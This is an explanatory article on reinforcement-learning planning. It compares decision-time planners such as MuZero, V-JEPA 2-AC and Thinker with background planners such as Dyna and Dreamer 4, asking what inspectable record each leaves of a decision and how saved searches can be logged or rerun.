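# Decision-time and background planning in reinforcement learning: which leaves an inspectable record of each decision?

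## What are the two kinds of planning, and what would count as a record of a decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents contain a model of their surroundings, which is used in two main ways. Some agents run the model before every action to compare the possible outcomes of their options. Others use the model only during training, to learn a rule for choosing actions, and later follow that rule without simulating anything.

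Engineers mostly choose between these designs based on speed and performance, but the choice also affects what an investigator can find out afterwards. An agent that compares possible futures has to compute them first, so an engineer can save them and read them later, while a trained rule may produce only the action.

### The learning loop

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a hallway with 30% of its battery left. Its state is where it is, how much charge it has left and which floors are still dirty. Its possible actions are to clean the kitchen, clean the bedroom or return to its charging dock. Each action changes the state and produces a numerical reward. The designers might give one point per square metre cleaned and subtract 50 points if the battery runs out away from the dock. The robot then chooses another action in the new state.

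The agent aims for a large total reward, which can mean passing up a large next reward. Researchers usually write the total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A value estimate is the predicted total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in that state, expressed as a single number. For example, a value of 20 for "in the bedroom with 18% battery" combines every room the robot might still clean and every chance of its getting stranded, and nobody can recover those possibilities from the 20.

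A world model predicts what follows from an action, such as the next state and the reward. Designers can supply it, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it from experience. A rollout is one simulated sequence of actions and predicted results inside the model. Many agents, called model-free, have no world model and learn only from real experience.

### Two uses of a world model

In reinforcement learning, planning has a broader meaning than the everyday one of thinking ahead before acting. *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of McGill University lecture slides, defines it as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, whenever that computation happens. The standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, divides planning into two kinds according to whether it is used to choose the current action, and later authors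 have largely kept this division.

In decision-time planning, an agent uses a world model to compare possible futures from its current state before choosing each action. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, describe it as a computation that outputs one action for the current state. The agent runs the model forward from that state, computes value estimates that apply only there, and starts over at the next state.

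For the vacuum cleaner, the simplest version looks one step ahead. The robot uses its model to predict the reward and next state for each action, then adds the reward to γ times the estimated value of that state. With γ at 0.9, the computation might run as follows.

| Option | Predicted reward | Predicted next state | Value estimate there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 12 | In the kitchen, 8% battery | −10 | 3 |
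| Clean the bedroom | 8 | In the bedroom, 18% battery | 20 | 26 |
| Return to the dock | 0 | On the dock, full battery | 30 | 27 |

The robot returns to its dock. Real planners usually look further ahead. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) gives the general form, which adds up the discounted rewards over a rollout of H steps, then adds γ^H times a value estimate for the point where the rollout stops. The shorter the rollout, the more the score depends on the value estimate. Someone reading the computation afterwards can see from the simulated steps what the agent expected to happen, but the value estimate shows only how good the rest looked.

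When actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, the planner cannot list every option, so it samples or optimises whole sequences of actions. The usual method is model predictive control. As *DynamAuction* (2026) describes it, the agent optimises a sequence over a fixed horizon, executes only the first action, and plans again at the next step. The agent may therefore never carry out most of a plan, so a saved plan records what the agent expected to do at that moment, not necessarily what it went on to do.

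Background planning means using a world model to improve a stored policy or value estimate, away from the moment of choice. Dyna-Q, an early and very simple example, shows the mechanism. Suppose the vacuum cleaner sits on its dock at night. It picks at random a state it has met before and an action it has tried there, asks the model for the reward r and next state s′, and adjusts its stored value estimate Q by the rule

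Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the stored estimate for cleaning the kitchen at 30% battery is 15. The model predicts a reward of 12 and a next state whose best action has a value of −10, so the simulated experience gives a target of 12 − 9 = 3. With α at 0.1, the estimate drops from 15 to 13.8. The robot repeats this thousands of times for different remembered situations, mixing in updates from real cleaning.

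The next afternoon, back in the hallway at 30%, the robot looks up its stored estimates and takes the action with the highest one. After enough practice, those estimates may have settled at 3, 26 and 27, the scores in the table. The robot no longer has the information in the columns between the option and the score. Many background planners keep even less. In Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour from imagined rollouts, a policy network chooses the action, and the agent doesn't need to compute a value for each option when it acts. This is a reactive policy, meaning one that acts by evaluating its network without simulating futures in an explicit world model.

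Engineers still build both designs because each has drawbacks. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), background planning does its computation during training and then acts quickly, while decision-time planning can adapt at once to a changed goal and benefit from extra computing time, but is exposed to the model's errors anew at every step. A chess program can take a minute over a move, but a walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, which leaves far less time for search.

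### From a computation to a record

Decision-time planning makes a record of each decision possible, but most decision-time planners discard their working, so the record exists only if someone writes code to save it. According to the McGill slides, heuristic search, the classical method of looking ahead through a tree of possible continuations, computes values for the current choice and then typically discards them. In the methods Alver and Precup study, simulated experience serves only to select the action, and the agent updates its lasting value estimates from real experience alone. Discarding the working does the agent little harm, since in a large world it seldom meets the same state twice, but it leaves an investigator with almost no evidence of how the agent chose.

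An engineer could also save a log of the simulations a background planner runs each night. The log would show how the robot got its stored values, through thousands of small adjustments across many situations. None of those adjustments would be a comparison the robot made in the hallway that afternoon.

A record of one decision needs four parts: the options the agent considered, the outcomes it predicted for them, how it scored them, and the rule it used to choose. Each part gives information that the others don't. The table above contains the first three.

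The list of options shows what the agent left out. If the robot's planner never generated "clean the hallway", a reader can't tell from the scores why the hallway stayed dirty. Predicted outcomes show what the agent expected, but how useful they are depends on the type of model that produced them. The McGill slides distinguish models that give every possible next state with its probability, models that draw one possible next state at random, and models that give the average. The average can be misleading. If the kitchen door is open half the time, an averaging model may predict a half-open door, which the robot will never face.

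Scores show how close the decision was, which the action alone does not. Docking scored 27 and the bedroom 26, so a slightly different guess about the battery would have sent the robot to the bedroom.

People most easily forget to record the choice rule, perhaps because "take the highest score" seems too obvious to write down, but many agents follow a different rule. Both of the simple algorithms that Alver and Precup compare, Dyna-Q and a planner that runs rollouts before each action, choose "ε-greedily", which means they take the best-scoring action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, to keep exploring. If the vacuum cleaner had set off for the kitchen, with its score of 3, a reader without the choice rule would look for a fault in the model, even though the cause might have been a random draw.

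### Readable, accurate, causal

A complete record can still fail any of three largely independent tests. It is readable if a person can understand it, accurate if its predictions are right, and causal if it produced the action.

Suppose the manufacturer has added a safety rule that always sends the robot back to the dock when its battery is below 35%. The planner still runs in the hallway, and the robot still saves the table. Even if every entry is readable and every prediction is correct, the record fails the causal test, because the robot docks under the safety rule and would have docked even if the bedroom had scored 100. Watching the robot would not reveal this, since the rule produces the same action that scores highest in the table. An engineer would have to change a score, run the decision again and see whether the action changes. Any table produced by running a world model after a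 reactive policy has already acted fails the test in the same way, however sensible the table looks.

If the safety rule is removed and the dock is unplugged, the robot drives to the dock because its model predicts a full battery, but the battery stays at 30%. The record correctly shows why the robot moved, even though the prediction in it was false. This is often the most useful kind of record for an investigator because it makes the faulty prediction easy to find.

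When a record is hard to read, usually only one part of it is. Many learned models represent a situation as a latent state, a vector of numbers that a person can't interpret directly. Gao and colleagues' agent, for example, encodes the current state as such a vector and simulates forward from there. In a table built on latent states, the options would still have names and the scores would still be ordinary numbers, but "in the bedroom, 18% battery" would become a long row of decimals. A reader could see that the dock scored higher, and by how much, but not what situation the model predicted there.

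Accuracy is hard to check because the robot can compare prediction with outcome only for the action it took, not for the kitchen and bedroom rows. The Shanghai team points out that a planner searches for high predicted reward, so it systematically finds the places where the model is too optimistic. The row for the chosen action is therefore more suspect than the others. Errors also build up over a long rollout, because the model makes each prediction from its own previous one.

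Whether a record passes the accuracy test also depends on what its predictions have to be right about. Alver and Precup define a value-equivalent model as one in which the best policy found by planning is also a best policy in the real environment. The definition doesn't require the model's states to resemble real ones, so a planner with such a model could choose perfectly and still leave a record of false predictions about future states. That record would pass the test only for a reader who cares about the choice rather than the predicted states.

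### Designs between the two ends

Decision-time and background planning are the ends of a range, and many agents do some of both. Writers who need two clean categories define background planning as whatever is not decision-time planning. Alver and Precup classify an agent as a decision-time planner if it does any planning while it acts, even if parts of its method run offline, and put the rest in the other group. McLeod, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman*, a software toolbox for building such agents, likewise describe background planners as essentially all planning methods that are not decision-time planners. This is a reasonable way to organise software, but it also means that the label "decision-time" can cover an agent whose choices depend mostly on a stored policy. MuZero, a game-playing agent, searches before every move, but the search refines moves that come from a learned policy.

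Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the two kinds of planning by purpose. Decision-time planning reasons about the decision the agent is about to make, while background planning does not immediately improve the next decision. Gao and colleagues note that background planning typically trains a policy on imagined experience, but their agent does all of this training for the decision at hand. Before each action, it makes temporary copies of its policy and value estimate. It runs rollouts from the current state, collects the imagined steps in a store that starts empty at every decision, and trains both copies on them. After a set number of rounds, it acts with the refined copy of the policy. By Zhao's definition this is decision-time planning, although the agent never needs to list its options and score each one.

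Some recent robot systems are even harder to classify. The Shanghai team describes "world action models", which predict a future and generate the action that would bring it about in a single process, so the model and the policy are no longer cleanly separated. One of them, DreamZero, produces future video frames together with the robot's movements. Saving the video would preserve a prediction that a person can watch, but it would include rejected alternatives only if the system had generated several futures and chosen among them.

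## What does an agent that plans before each action leave behind?

An agent that plans before each action discards most of what it computes. DeepMind's MuZero is a good example because its designers published every step of its search, including the constants. MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games, and it learned a model of each one without access to the rules.

Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that grows a tree of simulated futures and spends most simulations on promising branches. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), it used 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

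### One search in MuZero

The search uses three learned functions. The first encodes recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions) as a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and produces a value estimate and a policy prior, a network's immediate guess at good actions, which guides the search.

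The latent state for the present moment is the root of the tree. Each simulation starts there and moves down one action at a time. At every state it passes through, it takes the action with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking the action, and P is the action's prior. The visit count n is how many simulations have passed through the action, and N is the total for all the actions available in that state. The first term is larger for actions that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for actions that have a high prior and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks for an action each time the search tries it. The factor c sets the balance between the two terms. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

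Suppose the vacuum cleaner in the hallway uses this search and has run nine simulations across its three options. The square root of 9 is 3, so with c at 1.25 the scores are as follows.

| Option | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the dock | 0.6 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.72 |
| Clean the bedroom | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.78 |
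| Clean the kitchen | 0.1 | 0 | 0 (unvisited) | 0 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.375 |

The tenth simulation therefore goes to the bedroom. The values lie between 0 and 1 because MuZero rescales them, using the lowest and highest values it has found in the tree so far. Without this step, the values in a game with scores in the thousands would be so large that the second half of the rule would have almost no effect.

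From the bedroom, the simulation keeps applying the same rule down the tree until it reaches an action that no simulation has tried. The model predicts a reward and a new latent state for that action, and the third function supplies a value estimate and priors for the new state. The search then adds the state to the tree, one per simulation. Older versions of MCTS played random moves from this point to the end of the game to see who won. MuZero uses its learned value estimate instead (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*).

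The search then updates each action on the path. It adds the discounted rewards from that point on to the discounted value estimate at the end, and includes the total in the action's average. If the tenth simulation returned 0.10, the bedroom's average would fall from 0.50 to (3 × 0.50 + 0.10)/4 = 0.40 and its visit count would rise to 4. Its selection score would drop to 0.64 and the dock's would now be 0.74, so the eleventh simulation would go to the dock.

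The search is slow to try the kitchen because the kitchen has a low prior and no value of its own, so its score grows only with the square root of the total number of visits. If the other two averages stayed at 0.40 and 0.50, the search would first try the kitchen after 28 visits. A robot with time for only 20 simulations would act before the search had tried it.

### The table an inspector would see

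Suppose the search stops after nine visits and an engineer saves its data on the robot's three options. The rewards are the ones the robot's model predicted in the earlier example.

| Option | Predicted reward | Predicted next state | Average value | Visits | Chance of being chosen, T = 1 | Chance of being chosen, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the dock | 0 | A vector | 0.40 | 6 | 67% | 94% |
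| Clean the bedroom | 8 | A vector | 0.50 | 3 | 33% | 6% |
| Clean the kitchen | Not computed | Not computed | None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns come from MuZero's rule for choosing actions. MuZero raises each action's visit count to the power 1/T and draws an action at random with probability proportional to the result. Lowering T, called the temperature, makes the draw favour the most-visited action more strongly. During training on Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so that the agent explored less as it improved.

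The robot will probably return to its dock, even though the bedroom has the higher average value. The bedroom also has the higher selection score, but that score only determines where the next simulation goes.

The options are the easiest of the four parts of a decision record to recover, because MuZero gives every legal action an entry at the root. The search may not have examined every action that has an entry, though, and only the zero in the visits column shows that it didn't examine the kitchen. The tree also stores the scores, as averages and visit counts. It does not store the choice rule, so an engineer has to save the temperature and the random draw separately.

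The predicted outcomes are the weakest part of the record, because Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the latent states only to support predictions of rewards, values and policies. MuZero checks move legality only at the root, so deeper in the tree a simulated line of play can contain an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. MuZero learns to give such moves low priors, but they can still appear in the tree. A search record can also mislead if the model's predictions are wrong or if the prior largely determines the visit counts.

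MuZero itself keeps only a little of this. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports that MuZero stores five things after each move for use in training: the observation, the action, the reward, the probabilities computed from the search's visit counts, and one overall value for the root. An investigator could learn from these that the robot gave the dock two-thirds of its simulations, but could not recover the separate values for the dock and the bedroom or any of the predicted outcomes. Even the stored items are temporary, because the training program keeps only the most recent million board games.

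### Scoring whole action sequences

A robot arm has too many possible movements to list in a table, so many robot planners use model predictive control instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC is one such planner. The user gives it a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place, and it tries to move the arm so that the camera image matches the photograph.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how a planner chooses a robot arm's movements. An encoder turns the current camera image and a photograph of the goal into grids of numbers called features. The planner then draws several hundred candidate action sequences at random from bell curves centred on no movement. For each candidate, the world model predicts the features of the camera image after those actions, and the planner adds up the differences between those features and the goal's. It keeps the candidates with the smallest totals, refits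 the bell curves to them, and draws again, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. After the last round, the planner takes the centres of the final bell curves as its plan, and the arm carries out the first action.

In one set of robot tests, the planner looked one action ahead and drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. It scored 8,000 possible actions for every action the robot performed, which took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. When the tests used Cosmos, a video-prediction model, as the world model instead, planning each action took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates.

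A log of this search would be long but could still lack a prediction for the action the arm took. That action is the centre of the final bell curves, an average of good candidates that the planner may never have simulated. Suppose the best candidates passed a bottle on the left and on the right. Their average would hit the bottle, and no row of the log would predict the collision. This is less likely when the scores change smoothly from one action to the next, as they do in the V-JEPA 2 paper's map of scores for a simple reaching task. An engineer can add the missing prediction by running the model once more on the chosen action and saving the result.

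The engineer also has to decide what to leave out of the log. The features for one predicted image form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 numbers, so saving them for all 8,000 candidates would take almost three billion numbers per movement. Each candidate action takes only seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), and its score takes one more. A sensible log would keep all the actions and scores, but keep the predicted features only for the chosen action and perhaps a few rivals.

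In V-JEPA 2-AC, a score is the distance between the encoder's representations of a predicted image and a goal image. Unlike a score in MuZero, it includes no reward or estimate of the long-term future. A reader therefore needs the goal image to interpret the score. When the arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC uses three goal images in turn, spending 4 steps on the first, 10 on the second and 4 on the third. A reader with only the final goal image would not know why the arm spent its first four steps moving towards the object and away from the destination.

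The engineers also limited the planner's options. In its settings, they capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger ones, so no candidate in the log will exceed that distance.

Newer planners make parts of this record easier to read. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) use the same method with a world model of up to 8 billion parameters, and spread the work over several graphics processors so that planning takes a few seconds. They also trained a decoder that turns predicted features into video. An inspector could watch what the model predicted for a chosen movement, which nobody can do with MuZero's latent states. However, the world model predicts only five moments per second and the video has 20 frames per second, so the decoder generates three of every four frames without a matching prediction. The planner compares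 features directly and never uses the video.

Other planners plan on two levels. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* introduces ALPS, which first plans a path through subgoals and then chooses actions to reach each one in turn. A subgoal such as "the doorway" may explain a turn that makes no sense as a step towards the final goal, so a log of ALPS should include the planned subgoals as well as the actions.

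### An agent that learns how to plan

In MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC, people wrote the rule that turns simulations into an action. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) had the agent learn that rule. They tested the agent mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can make a level unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner.

Thinker treats using its world model as another kind of action. Before each real move, it takes 19 imaginary steps. At each one, a neural network chooses a move to try in the model and whether to continue from the resulting position or go back to the real one. The program forces it back after five moves in a row, because the model may be inaccurate further ahead. After every imaginary step, the network receives the model's hidden state and a short summary of the search so far, with the average return, the best return and the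 visit count for each move. On the twentieth step, the network's output becomes the real move.

The same network makes the imaginary and the real moves, and training rewards it only for what happens in the real game. The design doesn't require it to choose the move with the best rollout, or to use its rollouts at all. Chung and colleagues say an agent could learn to ignore the model if planning didn't help.

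Thinker's record is nearly the reverse of MuZero's. Its model predicts images of the game, so a person can look at each rollout and see which box the agent imagined pushing. But the rule that connects those rollouts to the move is spread across a network's weights. In one example from Chung and colleagues, the agent imagines four plans and then follows the third for five moves, which they describe as "likely due to its high rollout return". They could see the complete search but still had to infer why the agent chose that plan.

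They analyzed 20,000 searches statistically to find the agent's rule for choosing moves. The agent usually took a move that ranked first by visit count or by return, and the highest return of any rollout starting with a move best predicted its choice. They also applied MuZero's rule to the same searches, with the temperature at 0.25. That rule chose the most-visited move more than 80% of the time, but only about half of those moves also had the highest return. The two rules can therefore pick different moves from the same search, and someone who interpreted Thinker's visit counts like MuZero's would often be wrong about why it chose a move.

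Other experiments show that the rollouts do affect what the agent does. An agent trained with random imaginary moves instead of its own solved far fewer levels. Varying how many imaginary steps a fully trained agent could take also showed that planning clearly improved its results. This is good evidence that Thinker's searches pass the causal test on average, but it doesn't establish that a particular rollout caused a particular move.

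A rollout in Thinker's log may also show actions the agent imagined in order to avoid them. In the Atari game Breakout, the agent sometimes imagines missing the ball and then plays the real shot well. In Sokoban, it tends to abandon a rollout and start again after imagining pushing a box somewhere it can't be retrieved. Researchers therefore have to decide which rollouts count as the agent's plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) used the most-visited rollout for MuZero but kept all of Thinker's rollouts, because these don't generally reveal which action the agent will take. Even MuZero may depart from its most-visited rollout after one move, since it searches again at the next step.

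A log of a single decision could also miss the influence of Thinker's memory. The standard version has a recurrent network that can look back over 40 steps, which covers two full rounds of planning, so something the agent imagined before its previous move can influence the current one. Designers can avoid this problem by removing the memory, because everything the network uses to choose a real move is then in its input at that moment. When Chung and colleagues did this but kept the summary, the agent played about as well and trained in three days instead of seven.

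### Saving a search or running it again

To examine a decision later, an engineer can either save the finished search or save all of its inputs and rerun it. The second option takes less space per decision and lets the engineer experiment, but it works only if the rerun matches the original search.

Google DeepMind's *Mctx*, a software library for MCTS, includes a MuZero search. A program that calls this search must supply the network weights, a random key (the seed for the random number generator), the root, the function that runs the world model and the number of simulations. The call returns an action and weights over the possible actions. The documentation of *mctx-az*, an extension of the library, shows that the finished tree is available from the same output, so an engineer can save the tree without changing the search.

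The inputs differ from one planner to another.

| What to save | MuZero | V-JEPA 2-AC | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All three learned functions | Encoder and world model | World model and the network that chooses moves |
| Observation | Recent images and actions, and the legal moves | Camera image, arm position and current goal image | Current game images |
| Random seed | For exploration noise in training and the final draw | For every candidate action | For any random draws of imaginary or real moves |
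| Settings | Number of simulations, constants, temperature | Candidates, rounds, horizon, movement limit | Number of steps, depth limit |
| Carried over from earlier | Nothing in the standard version | Nothing in the standard version | The agent's memory, if it has one |

The last row matters because a program using mctx-az can keep the part of the tree below the action it took and continue from there at the next move, which saves a lot of repeated work. Each search then depends on the one before it, so re-running the tenth move of a game from an empty tree would give different visit counts, even with the correct weights and seed.

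Each log entry should also identify the exact version of the network's weights, because they change throughout training. MuZero's game-playing program loads new weights every 1,000 training steps. A version called MuZero Reanalyze repeats old searches with the latest weights to get better training targets. The new search tree reflects the current network's evaluation of the old position, so an investigator needs the weights the agent had at the time to recover the reasons for its original decision.

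Even with all of these inputs, a repeated search may not match the original, because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. On a machine that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and so would adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs from the same input.

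A search can magnify these differences. In the vacuum cleaner's search, with the averages held at 0.40 and 0.50, the bedroom scores 0.6499 after 27 visits and the kitchen 0.6495. A small rounding error in the bedroom's value would send the next simulation to the kitchen, and the two trees would then differ. Usually this would matter little, since the search would soon try both options anyway, but in a close decision the robot could end up in a different room.

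Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language and image models, which run on the same kinds of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes getting bit-for-bit identical results from repeated runs on one machine, which is much easier, from getting them across different machines. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on a single device typically match, but different generations of graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, and they also round intermediate results differently.

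Even on one machine, software can make a rerun differ from the original. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that some software tests several methods for a calculation and picks one automatically, and the choice can vary between runs. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the number of inputs a processor handles together can change the order of addition, and that this number depends on how busy a server is. Mctx runs many searches side by side, so an engineer who repeats just one of them may get different rounding. Special routines give the same result for any number of inputs, as long as the model, the software and the device stay the same. The "deterministic" settings in common machine-learning software guarantee less, because they cover only some operations, as *EigenAI* (2026) warns.

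An engineer can therefore rely on re-running the planner to reproduce its search exactly if it uses routines of this kind and the original hardware and software are still available. A research group that keeps its own machines can meet these conditions, but they are much harder to meet for a robot whose manufacturer updates its software every month, or for an investigation that begins years after an accident. In those cases, the search must already have been saved.

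Saving a table of the root's statistics alongside the inputs protects against both problems. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a table of each root action's prior, visit count, value and reward takes up almost no space. If a repeated search produces exactly the same table, the engineer has good reason to trust the rest of the rebuilt tree. If it doesn't, the engineer still has the original table but has lost the deeper simulations.

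Rerunning a search that repeats exactly is also the best way to test what caused a decision. An engineer who suspects that the low prior kept the vacuum cleaner out of the kitchen can raise it from 0.1 to 0.6, change nothing else and run the search again. If the robot now heads for the kitchen, the prior made the difference. The engineer couldn't learn this from a saved tree, because it contains no simulations of the kitchen.

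## What is left of background planning when the agent acts?

A background planner may simulate far more futures than a search does, but it does so before the decision and keeps only their effect on its stored numbers. When the agent acts, it runs no search that an engineer could save or rerun.

### How Dyna turns simulations into stored values

Dyna, the design behind the vacuum cleaner that practises on its dock at night, is the simplest case. Richard Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes it as an agent that uses learning for "compiling planning results". Just as a compiled program can run without its source code, a Dyna agent can act without the simulations it learned from.

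In Sutton's earlier paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a real experience has to start from the agent's current state, but a hypothetical one can start anywhere. The agent learns from both in the same way, so you can't tell from a stored value how much of it came from real experience and how much from simulation.

In the earlier example, each update moved the robot's estimate for cleaning the kitchen one-tenth of the way towards a new target. After n updates with targets G₁ to Gₙ, the estimate is

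Qₙ = 0.9ⁿQ₀ + 0.1(0.9ⁿ⁻¹G₁ + 0.9ⁿ⁻²G₂ + … + Gₙ)

A simulated trip to the kitchen therefore has a weight of 10% at first, about 1% after 22 more updates and 0.05% after 50 more. An engineer who had logged every target could work through the sum and explain why the estimate is low, but without the log, the separate targets can't be recovered from the single stored number. Even with the log, the explanation soon involves many other estimates, because each target includes a stored value for the next state, which is itself a sum of targets.

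Most of those simulations did not involve the hallway. Alver and Precup (2022) note in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that background planning improves the estimates for many other states, well before the agent has to act in any of them.

Sutton explains in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* that because the agent acts without waiting for its planning, the planning can continue until the actions are the best possible, however long that takes. A robot could benefit from hours of planning that it would never have time to do while moving through a hallway.

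In a large task the agent can't keep a separate table entry for every situation, so it needs a learned function, such as a neural network. This also affects the record, because all of a network's estimates depend on shared weights. A simulated trip to the kitchen can therefore change what the robot does in the hallway, whereas updating the kitchen's entry in a table would leave the other entries unchanged.

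### How Dreamer 4 learns from imagined play

Dreamer 4 does its background planning with a network of 2 billion parameters. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing and from play that its world model simulated, and never played the real game during training.

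Dreamer 4's training begins with video prediction. A network called the tokenizer compresses each frame into 8,192 numbers and can turn them back into a picture. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions. After this pretraining phase, Dreamer 4 has a world model but no policy.

Fine-tuning adds the policy. The researchers give the transformer an extra input for the current task, such as mining iron ore, and attach two small networks, called heads, to its output. The policy head learns to predict what the human player did, which produces an agent that imitates people. The reward head learns to predict the reward.

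The background planning happens in the last phase, imagination training. The agent takes a moment from one of the recordings and continues it inside the world model. The policy head picks an action, the transformer predicts the next frame, and the two repeat this to produce a rollout. The reward head gives each step a reward r, and a new value head gives it a value estimate v. Working backwards from the end of the rollout, the training program computes a return for each step:

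Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here γ is 0.997, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the return depends on the rest of the rollout rather than on the value estimate. If the return is at least v, the imagined action turned out at least as well as expected, and the program makes that action more likely. Otherwise the program makes it less likely.

The program uses only whether the return was higher or lower than v, not the size of the difference. An imagined action that was barely better than expected counts as much as one that was far better, so some of the information in the rollouts never reaches the policy. Another training term keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitates people.

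The transformer stays frozen during this phase and only the policy and value heads change, so everything the policy gained from imagined practice is in those heads. In *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, an independent reproduction trained on a small task called "ball in cup", the two heads are a 7 MB file that loads on top of a 507 MB agent.

Imagination training clearly changed what the agent did. Across 1,000 games, the imitation policy made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% and never found a diamond. After imagination training, the agent made the pickaxe in 29% of games and found a diamond in 0.7%.

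At the end of November 2026, Hafner's website listed no Dreamer model newer than Dreamer 4. Hafner now runs Embo, which is developing a model for humanoid robots by a similar method. According to Embo (2026), the model learns first from internet video, then from the robots' own experience, and then by reinforcement learning, and it practises motor skills in imagined scenarios. The announcement doesn't mention planning at the moment of action, so these robots may leave as little record of each decision as Dreamer 4 does.

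### What one action leaves behind

When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, the transformer processes the recent frames and the current task. The policy head turns the transformer's output into 144 probabilities, one for each of 23 keyboard controls and 121 mouse movements. Together, these controls and movements allow about a billion actions. The agent doesn't have to imagine any future frames to produce the probabilities.

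| Part of the record | A saved search from MuZero | One action from Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Every legal action, with its visit count | Probabilities for every control, with no comparison behind them |
| Predicted outcomes | A reward and a latent state for each simulated step | None |
| Scores | An average value for each action searched | At most one value estimate, for the whole situation |
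| Choice rule | Visit counts, temperature and a random draw | The probabilities and any random draw |

Dreamer 4 can act without a value estimate because its policy head doesn't use one. An engineer could also run the value head and save its output, but that output would fail the causal test because changing it would not change the action. The output also doesn't give separate values for the alternative actions.

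The probabilities are easy to mistake for scores. Suppose the vacuum cleaner worked like Dreamer 4 and gave the dock 70%, the bedroom 28% and the kitchen 2%. These numbers resemble the results of the three-option search, in which the dock received 67% of the simulations. An engineer can open the search tree and examine the simulations that make up that 67%, but the kitchen's 2% comes with no such record. It may be low because the people in the recordings seldom cleaned the kitchen on a low battery, or because the robot practised doing so and kept getting stranded.

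An engineer who saved the imitation policy could partly separate these causes. Because the transformer is frozen during imagination training, the old and new policy heads can run on the same input. If the old head gave the kitchen a probability of 20% and the new one gives it 2%, imagined practice caused the drop. The comparison would measure the combined effect of all the practice on this decision, but it wouldn't show what the robot had imagined.

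Dreamer 4's games do follow a readable plan, but the researchers wrote it. They give the agent a fixed list of 25 tasks, one at a time, from collecting logs to mining diamonds. A record of the current task would show that the agent was digging because it was supposed to find iron, but not why it dug to the left.

The world model also survives training, but it is a poor guide to what the policy will do. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* describes agents that lost a skill while their world models kept accurate knowledge of the task. In all three runs, the agent recovered the skill by imitating imagined sequences that its own model had graded, without new experience of the real environment. Someone who examined only the world model would have concluded that the agent could still do the task. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding situations in which a trained agent fails, takes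 account of this gap by adding to a Dreamer-style world model, among other things, a model of the agent's own actions.

### Why training logs don't fill the gap

An engineer could save every imagined rollout from training, with its actions, rewards and value estimates. But it would be hard to connect these records to any later action.

One problem is that the rollouts start from different situations than the ones the agent acts in. Dreamer 4's rollouts begin from moments in the recordings, while the agent is tested in newly generated Minecraft worlds. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner may have practised in many hallways, but never in this one with 30% battery and a chair in the doorway. So the most similar rollout in the log could differ in the detail that mattered for the decision.

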